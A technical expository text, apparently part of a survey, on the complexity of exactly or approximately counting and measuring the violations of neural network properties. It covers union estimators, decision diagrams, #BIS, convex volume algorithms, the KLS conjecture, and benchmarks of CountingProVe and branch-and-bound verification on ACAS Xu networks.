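Deciding whether any input matches is trivial, because any rule that doesn't contradict itself has a match. A rule that fixes k of n bits has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ matches, so if no two rules overlap, adding these numbers gives the exact count. This is why the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues can add up its regions. If rules overlap, the sum counts some inputs more than once, and exact counting becomes #P-complete. Negating a 3-SAT formula gives a list of rules, each matching the inputs that make one clause false, so subtracting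 the number of inputs that match at least one rule from 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments.

This subtraction doesn't preserve the relative accuracy of an approximate count. If a formula with 100 variables has a single satisfying assignment, its negation has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1. A 1% error in the negation's count is vastly larger than the formula's count of one. An FPRAS for lists of rules therefore doesn't give one for 3-SAT.

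Richard Karp and Michael Luby found such an FPRAS in 1983. As *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains, it works for any collection of sets if one can compute the size of each set, sample uniformly from it and test whether a given element belongs to it:

1. Add up the sizes of all the sets. Call the total M.
2. Pick a set with probability proportional to its size, and then a random element of that set.
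3. Score 1 if no earlier set on the list contains the element, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat, and multiply M by the average score.

Suppose a network has ten input bits. Rule A is "x₁ = x₂ = 1", with 256 matches, and rule B is "x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 1", with 128. The total M is 384, but 64 inputs match both rules, so there are 320 violations. The algorithm picks A two thirds of the time and then always scores 1. It picks B one third of the time and then scores 1 only if x₁ = 0, which happens half the time. The average score is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, and 384 × 5/6 = 320.

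Each violation scores 1 only when paired with the first rule it matches, so the average score is the true count divided by M. With k rules, an input can match at most k of them, so the average is at least 1/k. For 1,000 rules, about 1.2 million samples are enough for a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, even if every rule fixes 60 bits and the violation rate is around 10⁻¹⁵.

*Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024) described an algorithm of this kind as still the state of the art for DNF counting. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) introduced a Monte Carlo method that in experiments ran at least 1,000 times faster than earlier algorithms.

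The union estimator also works when an input is a violation if at least one of many threshold neurons fires. Dyer's algorithm can approximately count and sample the inputs that make each neuron fire, and the estimator combines the results. This gives an FPRAS whatever the directions of the constraints, even if the number of neurons grows with the network. If a violation requires all the neurons to fire, there may be no FPRAS even for two neurons.

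### Decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* describes a network's behaviour on binary inputs as a flowchart. Each node tests one input bit and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1, and each path ends at a leaf marked "violation" or "no violation". The diagram is *free* if no path tests the same bit twice. A decision tree is a free diagram in which no two paths merge.

The formula from the earlier sections, (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), has a simple diagram that tests x₃ first. If x₃ = 1, both clauses are true and the input is a violation. If x₃ = 0, the diagram tests x₁ and x₂, and the input is a violation if they differ.

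The counting algorithm works up from the leaves and computes, for each node, the share of settings that lead to a violation. This share is the average of the shares at the node's two successors. Each node that tests x₂ has a share of ½, and so does the node that tests x₁. The top node has a share of (1 + ½)/2 = ¾, so six of the eight inputs violate the property. The computation takes one step per node and also shows whether any violation exists. If a path could test the same bit twice, some paths would be impossible and the averages would be wrong.

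Building the diagram is the hard part. Suppose a network checks whether two strings of 20 bits are equal. A diagram that alternates between the strings needs about 60 nodes, because it compares one pair of bits at a time. A diagram that reads the whole first string before the second needs over a million, because each possible first string needs its own node. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams with a fixed order of questions need exponential size to compute the middle bit of the product of two numbers, whatever the order. A polynomial-time method that turned every network into a free diagram would also allow exact counting in polynomial time for every network, which would imply P = NP.

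Approximate counting also works for *nondeterministic* diagrams, which are more compact. In these diagrams, a node may branch without reading a bit, and an input is a violation if at least one of its paths ends at a "violation" leaf. Exact counting is #P-complete because a list of rules is a special case, with one branch per rule. However, *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) cites an FPRAS by Kuldeep Meel and Alexis de Colnet for such diagrams if they read each bit at most once.

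### Comparing diagrams, neurons and networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares free decision diagrams, single threshold neurons (called perceptrons in the paper) and ReLU networks with several layers. Barceló and colleagues propose that one kind of model is more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are easier to answer. When some inputs have fixed values, the counting question is how many settings of the others make the model output 1.

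| Question | Free decision diagram | One threshold neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these fixed inputs guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | easy | complete for level 2 |
| How many settings give output 1? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |
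| The same, with small whole-number weights | has no weights | easy | #P-complete |
| The same, approximately | easy | FPRAS, even without randomness | no FPRAS under standard assumptions |

Exact counting is as hard for a single neuron as for a whole network. It is easier for the neuron only when the weights are small or an approximate count is enough. Counting is easier for decision diagrams than for neurons, but finding a small set of inputs that guarantees a decision is harder.

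The comparison measures difficulty relative to the size of the model. A diagram with a billion nodes therefore counts as easy, even if a small network computes the same function. Barceló and colleagues say they don't intend their notion of interpretability to be definitive.

### Constraints on a few variables at a time

A general classification exists for networks that check many small constraints. Each problem it covers has a fixed, finite list of constraint types, such as "x or y or z" or "x + y is even". An instance applies these types to any of its variables, and the task is to count the assignments that meet all the constraints. Since a small group of ReLU neurons can check each constraint, every such problem can also be stated as counting a network's violations.

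According to *The Complexity of Weighted Boolean #CSP with Mixed Signs* (2008), Nadia Creignou and Miki Hermann proved that exact counting is easy if every constraint type is *affine*, meaning that it can be written as linear equations modulo 2, and #P-complete otherwise. Affine constraints are the parity constraints used for hashing, and Gaussian elimination counts their solutions. For example, "x₁ + x₂ is even" and "x₂ + x₃ is odd" are two independent equations in three variables, so they have 2³⁻² = 2 solutions.

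Dyer, Leslie Ann Goldberg and Mark Jerrum classified the approximate version in *An approximation trichotomy for Boolean #CSP* (2007). If the constraint types aren't all affine, approximate counting is equivalent either to #SAT (counting a formula's satisfying assignments) or to a problem called #BIS. In the #SAT case, there is no FPRAS unless NP = RP.

#BIS is the guest-list problem with two families, where every refusal is between a member of one family and a member of the other. (The letters stand for "bipartite independent sets".) Let x be 1 if a member of the first family is invited, and let y be 1 if a member of the second family is *not* invited. A refusal then becomes the condition "if x then y". A network can check it with the neuron ReLU(x − y), which returns 1 only if the condition fails. If the network adds up these neurons and the forbidden output is 0, its violations are the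 compatible guest lists.

Suppose the first family consists of a₁ and a₂ and the second of b₁ and b₂. The pairs who refuse to come together are a₁ and b₁, a₂ and b₁, and a₂ and b₂. If nobody from the first family comes, there are four ways to invite the second. If only a₁ comes, b₂ may or may not come, which gives two more. If a₂ comes, nobody from the second family can, which gives one guest list with a₁ and one without. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8.

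The twin construction from the previous section doesn't prove that #BIS is hard to approximate. It uses an approximate count to find the size of the largest independent set, which a polynomial-time algorithm can already find when the graph is bipartite.

As of November 2026, it was not known whether #BIS, the problem of counting independent sets in a bipartite graph, can be approximated efficiently. *Approximating #BIS in $\exp(\widetilde{O}(n^{1/3}))$ Time* (Liu and Yin, 2026) reports that nobody has found a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) or proved that approximation is NP-hard. #BIS is conjectured to be strictly harder to approximate than the problems that have an FPRAS and strictly easier than #SAT. An approximation scheme does exist if every vertex on one side of the graph has at most five neighbors, however many neighbors the vertices on the other side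 have.

Liu and Yin's algorithm approximates #BIS for n people in time exp(O(n^(1/3) (log n)^(4/3))). The best earlier approximation algorithm took about 2^(0.2372n) steps. For a million people, the earlier algorithm would take about e^164,000 steps, compared with about e^3,300 for the new one if the constant hidden in its bound is 1.

Liu and Yin's algorithm is some evidence that #BIS is easier than #SAT. If 3-SAT with n variables could be reduced to #BIS with at most n^2.9 variables, the algorithm would solve 3-SAT in roughly exp(n^0.97) time, which would contradict the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, any reduction from 3-SAT that proves #BIS is NP-hard to approximate must increase the number of variables to nearly n³ or more.

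*Separations between #BIS and #IS* (Narang, 2026) studies a weighted version of the problem in which everyone has the same number of refusals and each guest multiplies a party's weight by a large constant λ. It proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the total weight within a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ for two families, but that the same task is NP-hard for general guest lists. The guarantee is loose. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 people, the estimate can be off by a factor of about 21,000. The paper also separates the two cases by their exponential running times, but that result lost its support in October 2026 because it assumes a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

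The classification doesn't cover a threshold neuron that reads all n inputs, because each constraint type on the fixed list involves a limited number of variables. It also doesn't cover a list of rules where one match is enough, because it requires every constraint to hold. Both of these counting problems have an FPRAS, although counting exactly is #P-complete. No problem that the classification covers has a known FPRAS if counting exactly is #P-complete, and an FPRAS for any such problem would also give one for #BIS.

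## What changes when the inputs are real numbers?

With real inputs there can be infinitely many violations, so the *violation volume*, the volume of the set of violations, replaces the violation count. The violation rate becomes this volume divided by the volume of the inputs that meet the precondition. The problem stays as hard as before for general networks. But any list of linear conditions that must all hold now describes a convex region, whose volume can be approximated by an FPRAS. With binary inputs, two such conditions can be enough to rule out an FPRAS.

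The network from the earlier sections computes y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1). Suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 1, and the property forbids outputs of 1.5 or less. The network violates the property if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at most 0.5, where only the first neuron is on, or if x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 1.5, where only the second is on. Each condition cuts a tetrahedron of volume 1/48 off a corner of the cube, so the violation volume is 1/24, or about 4.2%.

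In general, an activation pattern makes every weighted sum in the network a linear function of the inputs. If linear inequalities also define the precondition and the forbidden outputs, the violations with that pattern form at most one *polytope*, a convex region with flat sides. Each input has only one pattern, so polytopes from different patterns don't overlap, and the total volume of violations is the sum of their volumes. If the forbidden outputs don't form a convex set, one pattern can contribute several polytopes. For the property "the label is still dog", a pattern can contribute one polytope for each other label that might outscore "dog", and these polytopes can overlap.

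### Exact volumes

The violation volume isn't a #P function, because such a function returns whole numbers with polynomially many digits. Multiplying the volume by a common denominator doesn't solve this, because the exact volume of a polytope can take exponentially many bits to write, even if the polytope has a short description, as Jim Lawrence showed in 1991.

One such polytope consists of the points with x₁, ..., xₙ ≥ 0 that satisfy, for each i, the inequality

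xᵢ + (x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + ... + 2ⁿ⁻¹xₙ) ≤ 1.

The polytope's volume is a sum of the fractions 1/1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/2ⁿ, each added or subtracted, divided by n! × 1 × 2 × 4 × ... × 2ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 2 this is (1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 5/48. Each prime between 2ⁿ⁻¹ and 2ⁿ divides only one of the denominators in the sum, so it can't cancel and must divide the volume's denominator. For n = 20, the polytope has 40 inequalities with coefficients of at most 20 binary digits, but the product of these primes has about 750,000 binary digits, so the volume's denominator has at least that many.

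A #P oracle can still provide the leading digits of the volume by counting the violations on a fine grid. Errors arise only in grid cells that the boundary of some polytope passes through. N ReLU neurons produce at most 2ᴺ polytopes, so a grid with somewhat more than N + k binary digits per input gives about k correct binary digits of the volume.

Exact volumes are hard to compute even when they are short. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a single polytope is #P-hard, as Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*. A cube cut by one half-space is enough. If the weights are positive, the part of the cube where w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ is at most W has the volume

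(1/(n! × w₁ × ... × wₙ)) × the sum of ±(W − weight of S)ⁿ,

where S runs over all sets of inputs with a total weight of at most W, and the sign is plus for sets of even size and minus for sets of odd size. For x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, this gives (2² − 1² − 0²)/4 = ¾.

These are the sets that fit in a knapsack of capacity W, and one can recover their number from a few volumes:

1. Between two neighbouring whole-number capacities, the same sets contribute, so the sum is a polynomial of degree n in the capacity. Measuring the volume at n + 1 capacities determines this polynomial.
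2. Its leading coefficient is the number of even-sized sets that fit minus the number of odd-sized ones. For the earlier knapsack with weights 240, 350, 370 and 430 and capacity 1,000, it is 1 − 4 + 6 − 1 = 2.
3. To separate the sizes, add 10,000 to every weight and 20,000 to the capacity. Now all sets with fewer than two items fit, no set with more than two does, and a pair fits exactly when it did before. The coefficient becomes 1 − 4 + 6 = 3, so six pairs fit. Repeating this for the other sizes gives the total of 12.

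Linear programming can be used to check in polynomial time whether a polytope is empty, so for one half-space only computing the volume is hard. As with binary inputs, the computation is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because we can use a table to add up the signs of all sets with the same total weight.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows a similar gap for models that pass each input through its own function and add up the results. When the functions are smooth curves (cubic splines) and the inputs are real numbers, checking whether fixing a given set of inputs guarantees the decision takes polynomial time, but computing the share of settings of the other inputs that preserve the decision is #P-hard.

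### Approximating the volume of one convex region

Sampling from the surrounding cube doesn't work for a convex region in many dimensions. A ball that touches every side of a 100-dimensional cube fills only about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of it. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan found the first polynomial-time method in 1989. A standard version of it works like this:

1. **Start from a known volume.** Find a ball of radius r inside the region K.
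2. **Grow the ball.** Multiply its radius by 2^(1/n) again and again, and intersect each ball with K. This gives nested convex bodies that start with the small ball and end with K itself.
3. **Estimate the ratios.** Sample random points from each body and record the share that lies in the next smaller one.
4. **Multiply.** The volume of the small ball divided by all these shares is the estimate.

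Each share is at least one half. Shrinking a body towards the centre by a factor of 2^(1/n) halves its volume, and the shrunken copy lies inside the next smaller body because K is convex. If K has 100 dimensions and fits in a ball of radius 10r, there are about 333 steps. About 33,000 samples per step, or 11 million in total, are enough for a standard error of 10% in the final estimate.

The samples come from a random walk. The *ball walk* picks a random point in a small ball around the current one and moves there if that point is in K. *Hit-and-run* picks a random direction and then a random point on the line through K in that direction. Both walks only need to test whether a point satisfies the inequalities. Convex regions have no narrow necks, like the middle of an hourglass, that would make a walk mix slowly.

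*Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of steps fell from about n²³ in 1989 to n⁷ in 1993, n⁵ in 1997 and n⁴ in 2003, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/ε². The 2003 method replaced the sequence of roughly n bodies with about √n gradually changing probability distributions. In 2015, Ben Cousins and Santosh Vempala reached n³ by starting with a narrow bell curve inside K and flattening it until it was almost uniform. For n = 100, n²³ is 10⁴⁶ and n³ is 10⁶.

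The n³ method needs a *well-rounded* region, which contains a ball of radius 1 and lies mostly within about √n of the ball's center. Long, thin regions must be stretched first, and finding the right stretch requires samples from the region. Jia and colleagues therefore alternate between sampling and stretching. They use a few samples to find the thin directions, stretch the region along them, and then sample faster.

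This method gives an FPRAS for the violation volume whenever the violations form one convex region. An example is a network with many threshold neurons and the property that they never all fire at once.

### The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture

How fast these walks mix depends on the region's worst bottleneck. If an imaginary wall that divides a convex region in two is small compared with the volume on either side, the walk rarely crosses it. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture of 1995 states that flat walls are nearly the worst case. As Xinzhi Zhang (2026) explains in *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics*, an account for Microsoft Research, the worst flat wall and the worst wall of any shape differ by at most a constant factor, regardless of the number of dimensions.

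Song and Zhang proved the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits (KLS) conjecture in October 2026, in *An $O(1)$ Bound for the KLS Constant*. In the same month, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) built on a criterion by Song and Zhang to give another proof, in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*. They write that ChatGPT found most of the proofs and ideas in their paper.

According to Zhang's account, the result removes a major theoretical obstacle to understanding randomized algorithms. Its effect on running times is small because earlier bounds were close. In July 2026, Letwin had shown in *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$* that the factor grows at most like the fourth root of log n. The walk's running time depends on the square of this factor, so the proof removes a factor of √log n, which is about 2.6 for an image with 784 pixels. In *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball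 Walk*, Ruizhe Zhang (2026) had already noted that the ball walk takes about n² steps, up to logarithmic factors, and proved the same for hit-and-run. Both bounds assume a region with equal spread in all directions and a starting distribution that isn't too far from uniform.

Only the stretching relied on the conjecture, not the n³ volume method for well-rounded regions. Jia and colleagues expected in 2020 that a proof of the conjecture would bring the total for all convex regions down to n³, but the later bound that Ruizhe Zhang cites still has a term of n³·⁵ for the stretching. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (2026) reduces this term to about n³ membership tests and proves that no algorithm can do the stretching with noticeably fewer. Combined with the 2015 method, this gives a total of about n³/ε² for every convex region. A faster volume algorithm would have to avoid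 this kind of stretching. Its speed would still be limited, because *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves that uniform sampling takes nearly n² tests and derives a lower bound for volume from this.

### Why the method has to be random

An algorithm that can only test whether points lie in K needs randomness to avoid taking exponential time. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved that every deterministic algorithm of this kind takes exponential time, even if its estimate is allowed to be wrong by an exponentially large factor.

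György Elekes had found a simple argument for a result of this type. Suppose the answer is "yes" for every test point in a ball of radius 1 and "no" for every other point. Then K could be the whole ball or only the convex hull of the "yes" points, the smallest convex region containing them. Every point of the hull lies in a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to one of the "yes" points. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ of its volume, so after q tests the hull fills at most q/2ⁿ of the large ball. In 100 dimensions, even after a billion tests, the volume of K could be that of the ball or less than 10⁻²¹ of it.

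This argument doesn't apply to a random walk, because nobody can design the body in advance around the walk's random choices. A verifier can also read the inequalities that define each polytope, which give it more information than the answers to such tests. The theorem doesn't rule out a deterministic method that uses these inequalities, and one would exist if randomness turned out to be unnecessary for promise problems.

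### From one region to many

If a verifier supplies a list of M polytopes that don't overlap, one can estimate each volume and add the estimates. If the polytopes overlap, Karp and Luby's union estimator works with volumes in place of set sizes. Banerjee and colleagues show that about M volume estimates and M/ε² random samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

They also found that the usual guarantee for random walks is too weak for estimating the volume of a union. Suppose 200 convex bodies share a large common core, and each also has a small "petal" that makes up 1% of its volume. A sampler that never returns a point from the petals misses only 1% of each body, which is a small error by the usual measure. But together the petals have twice the volume of the core, so an estimate that misses them is too low by a factor of three. Banerjee and colleagues therefore require the sampler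 to have nearly the right density on almost all of each body, and prove that hit-and-run achieves this in polynomial time. They add that existing tools run much shorter walks than the theorems require, because the required lengths are impractical.

For networks, the bigger problem is the length of the list of regions. With n inputs, a layer of n ReLU neurons, each switching on when its own input exceeds ½, has 2ⁿ activation patterns. Even counting the regions is hard, according to Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. They found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network. One of their small networks has seven activation regions, but only five have positive area.

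| Question | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there more than one region? | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| How many regions are there? | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| How many, approximately? | unknown | hard even within an exponential factor |

For one hidden layer, the exact count is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof uses networks such as

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃),

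which has one region for each of the six ways to order three different numbers. The three neurons correspond to the edges of a triangle, and each region to a way of putting arrows on the edges without creating a cycle. The same construction works for any graph, and counting such arrangements of arrows is #P-complete. (Stargalla and colleagues also derive lower bounds on running times from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which have lost their support.)

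A large number of regions doesn't by itself make the violation volume hard to compute. If every input has its own neuron but whether an output is forbidden depends only on x₁, the volume is easy to compute despite the 2ⁿ activation patterns.

### A small cube for every satisfying assignment

To show that approximating the volume is hard for general networks, one can turn each satisfying assignment of a 3-SAT formula into a small cube of violations. The network first rounds every input with

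r(x) = 2ReLU(x − ¼) − 2ReLU(x − ¾),

which is 0 up to ¼, rises to 1 at ¾ and stays there. It then adds up a penalty for every r strictly between 0 and 1, namely the smaller of r and 1 − r, and the usual clause penalty ReLU(1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃), computed from the rounded inputs. The forbidden output is a total of 0 or less.

The total is 0 only if every input is at most ¼ or at least ¾ and the rounded inputs satisfy the formula. The violations therefore fill cubes with side ¼ in the corners of the unit cube, one for each satisfying assignment. A formula with n variables and N satisfying assignments gives a violation volume of N/4ⁿ. The formula with six satisfying assignments gives 6/64, or about 9.4%.

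The exact volume determines N, the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the volume is #P-hard. An estimate within any constant factor is enough to tell whether N is zero, so there is no FPRAS for the volume unless NP = RP. Each cube's volume is easy to compute, but finding which of the 2ⁿ corners have a cube requires solving the formula.

The cubes can be large. If r rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1/(50n) around ½, they fill about 98% of the space available to them. The violation rate on real inputs is then almost the same as the share of assignments that satisfy the formula.

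### Violations without volume

A network can have violations but a violation volume of zero. For example, if the output is |x₁ − x₂| and the property forbids 0, the violations form the diagonal of the unit square, which has no area. With the gadget of Sälzer and Lange, which accepts only the exact values 0 and 1, the violations are isolated points. The answer to the existence question is then yes, but a uniformly random real input violates the property with probability zero.

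A zero volume therefore doesn't prove that the property holds. On a computer the inputs come from a grid, and many grid points may lie in the thin set. With two inputs that each take 101 values, 101 of the 10,201 grid points, or about 1%, lie on the diagonal. This rate falls towards zero as the grid spacing shrinks, but for a sensor with 101 possible readings, the relevant rate is about 1%.

This can't happen if the forbidden outputs are defined by strict inequalities, such as "below 0", and the precondition is a box with positive width in every direction. Since the network is continuous, all points in the box close enough to a violation are also violations, and together they have positive volume.

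Deciding whether the volume of violations is positive is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because linear programming can check a short certificate, an activation pattern whose polytope has full dimension. The small cubes show that it is NP-hard. A multiplicative approximation of the volume is enough to decide this, but it can't show whether any violation exists when the set of violations has zero volume.

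### Few inputs or few neurons

If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, the algorithm that lists all linear regions takes polynomial time. It can also compute the exact volume of the set of violations by cutting each polytope of violations into simplices (the higher-dimensional versions of triangles) and adding up their volumes. The result has only polynomially many digits because the number of inputs is fixed.

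The earlier bound of 10⁵¹ regions for the ACAS Xu networks is too high. In d dimensions, a layer of h neurons divides each region into at most C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + ... + C(h, d) parts, where C(h, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the h neurons. These networks therefore have at most 2,369,936 parts per region at each layer, or about 10³⁸ regions after all six layers, which is still far too many to list.

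With one neuron per layer and a single input, a forbidden range of outputs again corresponds to an interval of inputs, whose length is the violation volume. With many inputs, the violations are the points where one weighted sum lies in some range, and these points form a slice of a cube. Computing the slice's volume exactly is #P-hard by the result of Dyer and Frieze, but the volume is easy to approximate because the slice is convex.

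Fixing the number of inputs but not the depth doesn't make the problem easier in general. Bournez and colleagues prove that the existence question is NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer and a single real input between 0 and 1. They add a subnetwork, two neurons wide, that outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ encoded assignments, and use the fourth neuron to carry its error to the end of the network. Their counting result for three neurons per layer covers only the encoded inputs, and extending it to all real inputs is an open problem even with a fourth neuron. Proving in this way that computing the volume is hard would require knowing how much length each satisfying assignment contributes to the set of zeros, whereas the existence proof only requires that each contributes something.

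## What does a quantitative guarantee cost in practice?

The computing time depends mainly on how rare the violations are, how many inputs the network has, and whether the user accepts a small chance of error. Random sampling can measure a violation rate of a few percent on a small network in less than a second. Bounds with no chance of error take minutes to hours to compute for networks with five inputs, and the time grows quickly with each additional input.

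### Six guarantees for one network

Imagine a network with 100 input bits, where all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs meet the precondition. Its violation rate is p.

| Guarantee | Complexity | What it takes | What the user may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | coNP-complete | one call to a yes/no verifier, which can take exponential time | The property holds on every input. |
| Exact rate | #P-complete | up to 2¹⁰⁰ network runs, or exponentially many verifier calls | The rate is exactly this number. |
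| Rate at most θ | PP-complete for θ = ½; as hard as the exact rate for arbitrary θ | the same as for the exact rate | The rate meets the limit, even if only by one input. |
| Rate within a factor of 1.8, with 90% confidence | no FPRAS unless NP = RP; polynomial time with an NP oracle | about 2,600 solver calls, or a number of runs proportional to 1/p | The rate has this order of magnitude, however small it is. |
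| Rate within ±1.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence | randomized polynomial time | about 11,800 runs | The rate is roughly this high. An estimate near zero doesn't show whether violations exist. |
| Rate at most b, with 95% confidence | randomized polynomial time, unless b is tiny | about 3/b runs without a violation | The rate is at most b, unless the sample was unlucky. |

At a million network runs per second, 11,800 runs take about a hundredth of a second, the three billion runs required for a bound of one in a billion take 50 minutes, and running all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs takes 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The time for solver calls is harder to predict, because one call may take milliseconds and the next may never finish.

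A proof that there are no violations implies all the other guarantees, so it makes sense to try a yes/no verifier first. Marzari and colleagues proved in 74 seconds that one ACAS Xu network never violates a standard safety property. Their approximate counter ran for 245 minutes on the same network and property and only bounded the violation rate between 0% and 2.54%.

### Exact counting and CountingProVe

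Marzari and colleagues timed their exact counter on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With two inputs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes, and with five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. At their usual spacing of 0.001, a grid over two inputs has about a million points, and a laptop can run such a small network on all of them in seconds. The exact counter is slower because it repeatedly calls a verifier along the border between violations and other inputs.

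The approximate counter CountingProVe took 34 to 45 minutes on the two-input networks and returned intervals for the violation rate about 3 percentage points wide. For one ACAS Xu network, it took 240 minutes and returned an interval of 2.35% to 5.22%.

CountingProVe samples some violations, splits the range of one input variable at their median, and keeps one of the two sides at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count the violations exactly. After s splits, it multiplies the count by 2ˢ and divides by the total number of inputs.

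Suppose 8 of 100 inputs are violations. If a split puts four on each side, the estimate is 8% whichever side the algorithm keeps. If it puts seven on one side and one on the other, the estimate is 14% or 2%. The average is 8% in both cases, because the algorithm keeps each violation with probability ½ at each split. It divides the estimate by 2^β for some small β, so by Markov's inequality the result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β).

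The algorithm repeats all this t times and returns the smallest result. That result is too high only if all t results are, so it is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt). An upper bound comes from applying the same method to the inputs that aren't violations. Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives each bound a confidence of 99.2%. (They claim the same confidence for the whole interval, but since either bound can fail, the argument only supports 98.4%.)

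The guarantee doesn't cover how close the bounds are to the true rate. With the bad split above, the smallest of 350 results would almost certainly be about 2%, a quarter of the true rate. If a network has one violation among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, nearly every repetition finds no violations, and the algorithm returns a lower bound of zero. This bound is valid, but it doesn't distinguish one violation from none, which an FPRAS would have to do. The guarantee therefore doesn't contradict the inapproximability results.

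The division by 2^β also limits the precision. Even with perfect splits, the lower bound for a true rate p is 2^(−β)p and the upper bound is 1 − 2^(−β)(1 − p), so the interval has width 1 − 2^(−β) for every p. This is 1.4 percentage points for β = 0.02 and 64.6 points for β = 1.5, where Marzari and colleagues measured 65.0 points. This width probably explains why Corsi and colleagues found that CountingProVe gives poor estimates for rates below about 1%. They use a formal verifier for those rates instead.

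A smaller β gives a narrower interval but needs more repetitions. For a network without violations, lowering the upper bound to one in a million at 99.2% confidence takes about 4.9 million repetitions, each with many samples and splits. Plain sampling reaches the same bound with 4.9 million single runs.

### Does CountingProVe run in polynomial time?

Marzari and colleagues argue that if every split shrinks the instance by at least a fixed fraction, a logarithmic number of splits leaves an instance of constant size, which even an exponential-time verifier can handle. This works if "size" means the number of possible inputs in the region. But polynomial time is defined by the length of the instance's description, and halving a region removes only one bit from that. With 100 input bits, seven halvings (about log₂ 100) leave 93 bits. Reducing the region to a few inputs takes nearly 100 halvings,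 which is still a polynomial number.

The assumption can fail, because the algorithm splits at the median of the violations. If the violations are all in one corner, one side of the split contains nearly all the inputs, and choosing that side hardly shrinks the region.

Splitting every region in the middle would make polynomial time possible, but the bounds may be useless. After 100 such splits, a single random input is left, and the exact count only requires running the network on it. The algorithm is then random sampling, and its lower bound is zero unless all 350 sampled inputs are violations.

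### What a formal counter adds to sampling

CountingProVe itself relies on sampling. Its settings allow 1.5 million samples per median for the small networks and 3 million for ACAS Xu. Three million inputs drawn uniformly at random from the input space would give the violation rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence. Since CountingProVe's guarantee is also probabilistic, it seems to have little advantage over plain sampling.

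The result of an exact counter, or of one that computes guaranteed bounds, doesn't depend on chance, and it can prove that a violation rate is zero. These counters also map where the violations are, so engineers can override the network in those regions.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes guaranteed bounds on a network's violation rate by dividing the input space into boxes. For each box, a fast but imprecise method bounds the network's output. If these bounds don't show that the box is entirely safe or entirely in violation, the box remains undecided. The algorithm splits undecided boxes in two, starting with the most probable. The total probability of the boxes shown to contain only violations is a lower bound on the violation rate, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound.

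For example, suppose a network adds two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property forbids sums above 1.6. The true violation rate is 8%. If a verifier cuts the square of possible inputs into quarters, three of them contain no violations because their sums never exceed 1.5, so the rate is at most 25%. Quartering the remaining square lowers the upper bound to 18.8%. Quartering the squares that are still undecided gives a lower bound of 4.7% and an upper bound of 15.6%.

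The user can stop at any time and still has valid bounds. On three ACAS Xu networks, the results for the same safety property were:

| Network | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | Branch and bound, 10 seconds | Branch and bound, 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.30% to 3.61% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4_9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
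| 5_8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a later tool by Marzari and others. The 2023 exact counter had timed out on all three networks. Boetius and colleagues ran their tool on an older desktop computer without a graphics card.

The undecided boxes lie along the border of the violating region. With five inputs, halving their total volume takes about 16 times as many boxes, because the border has four dimensions. The times for network 4_3 fit this estimate. An hour is 360 times as long as ten seconds, which is slightly more than 16 × 16, so the interval should shrink by slightly more than a factor of 4, and it shrank by a factor of 4.4.

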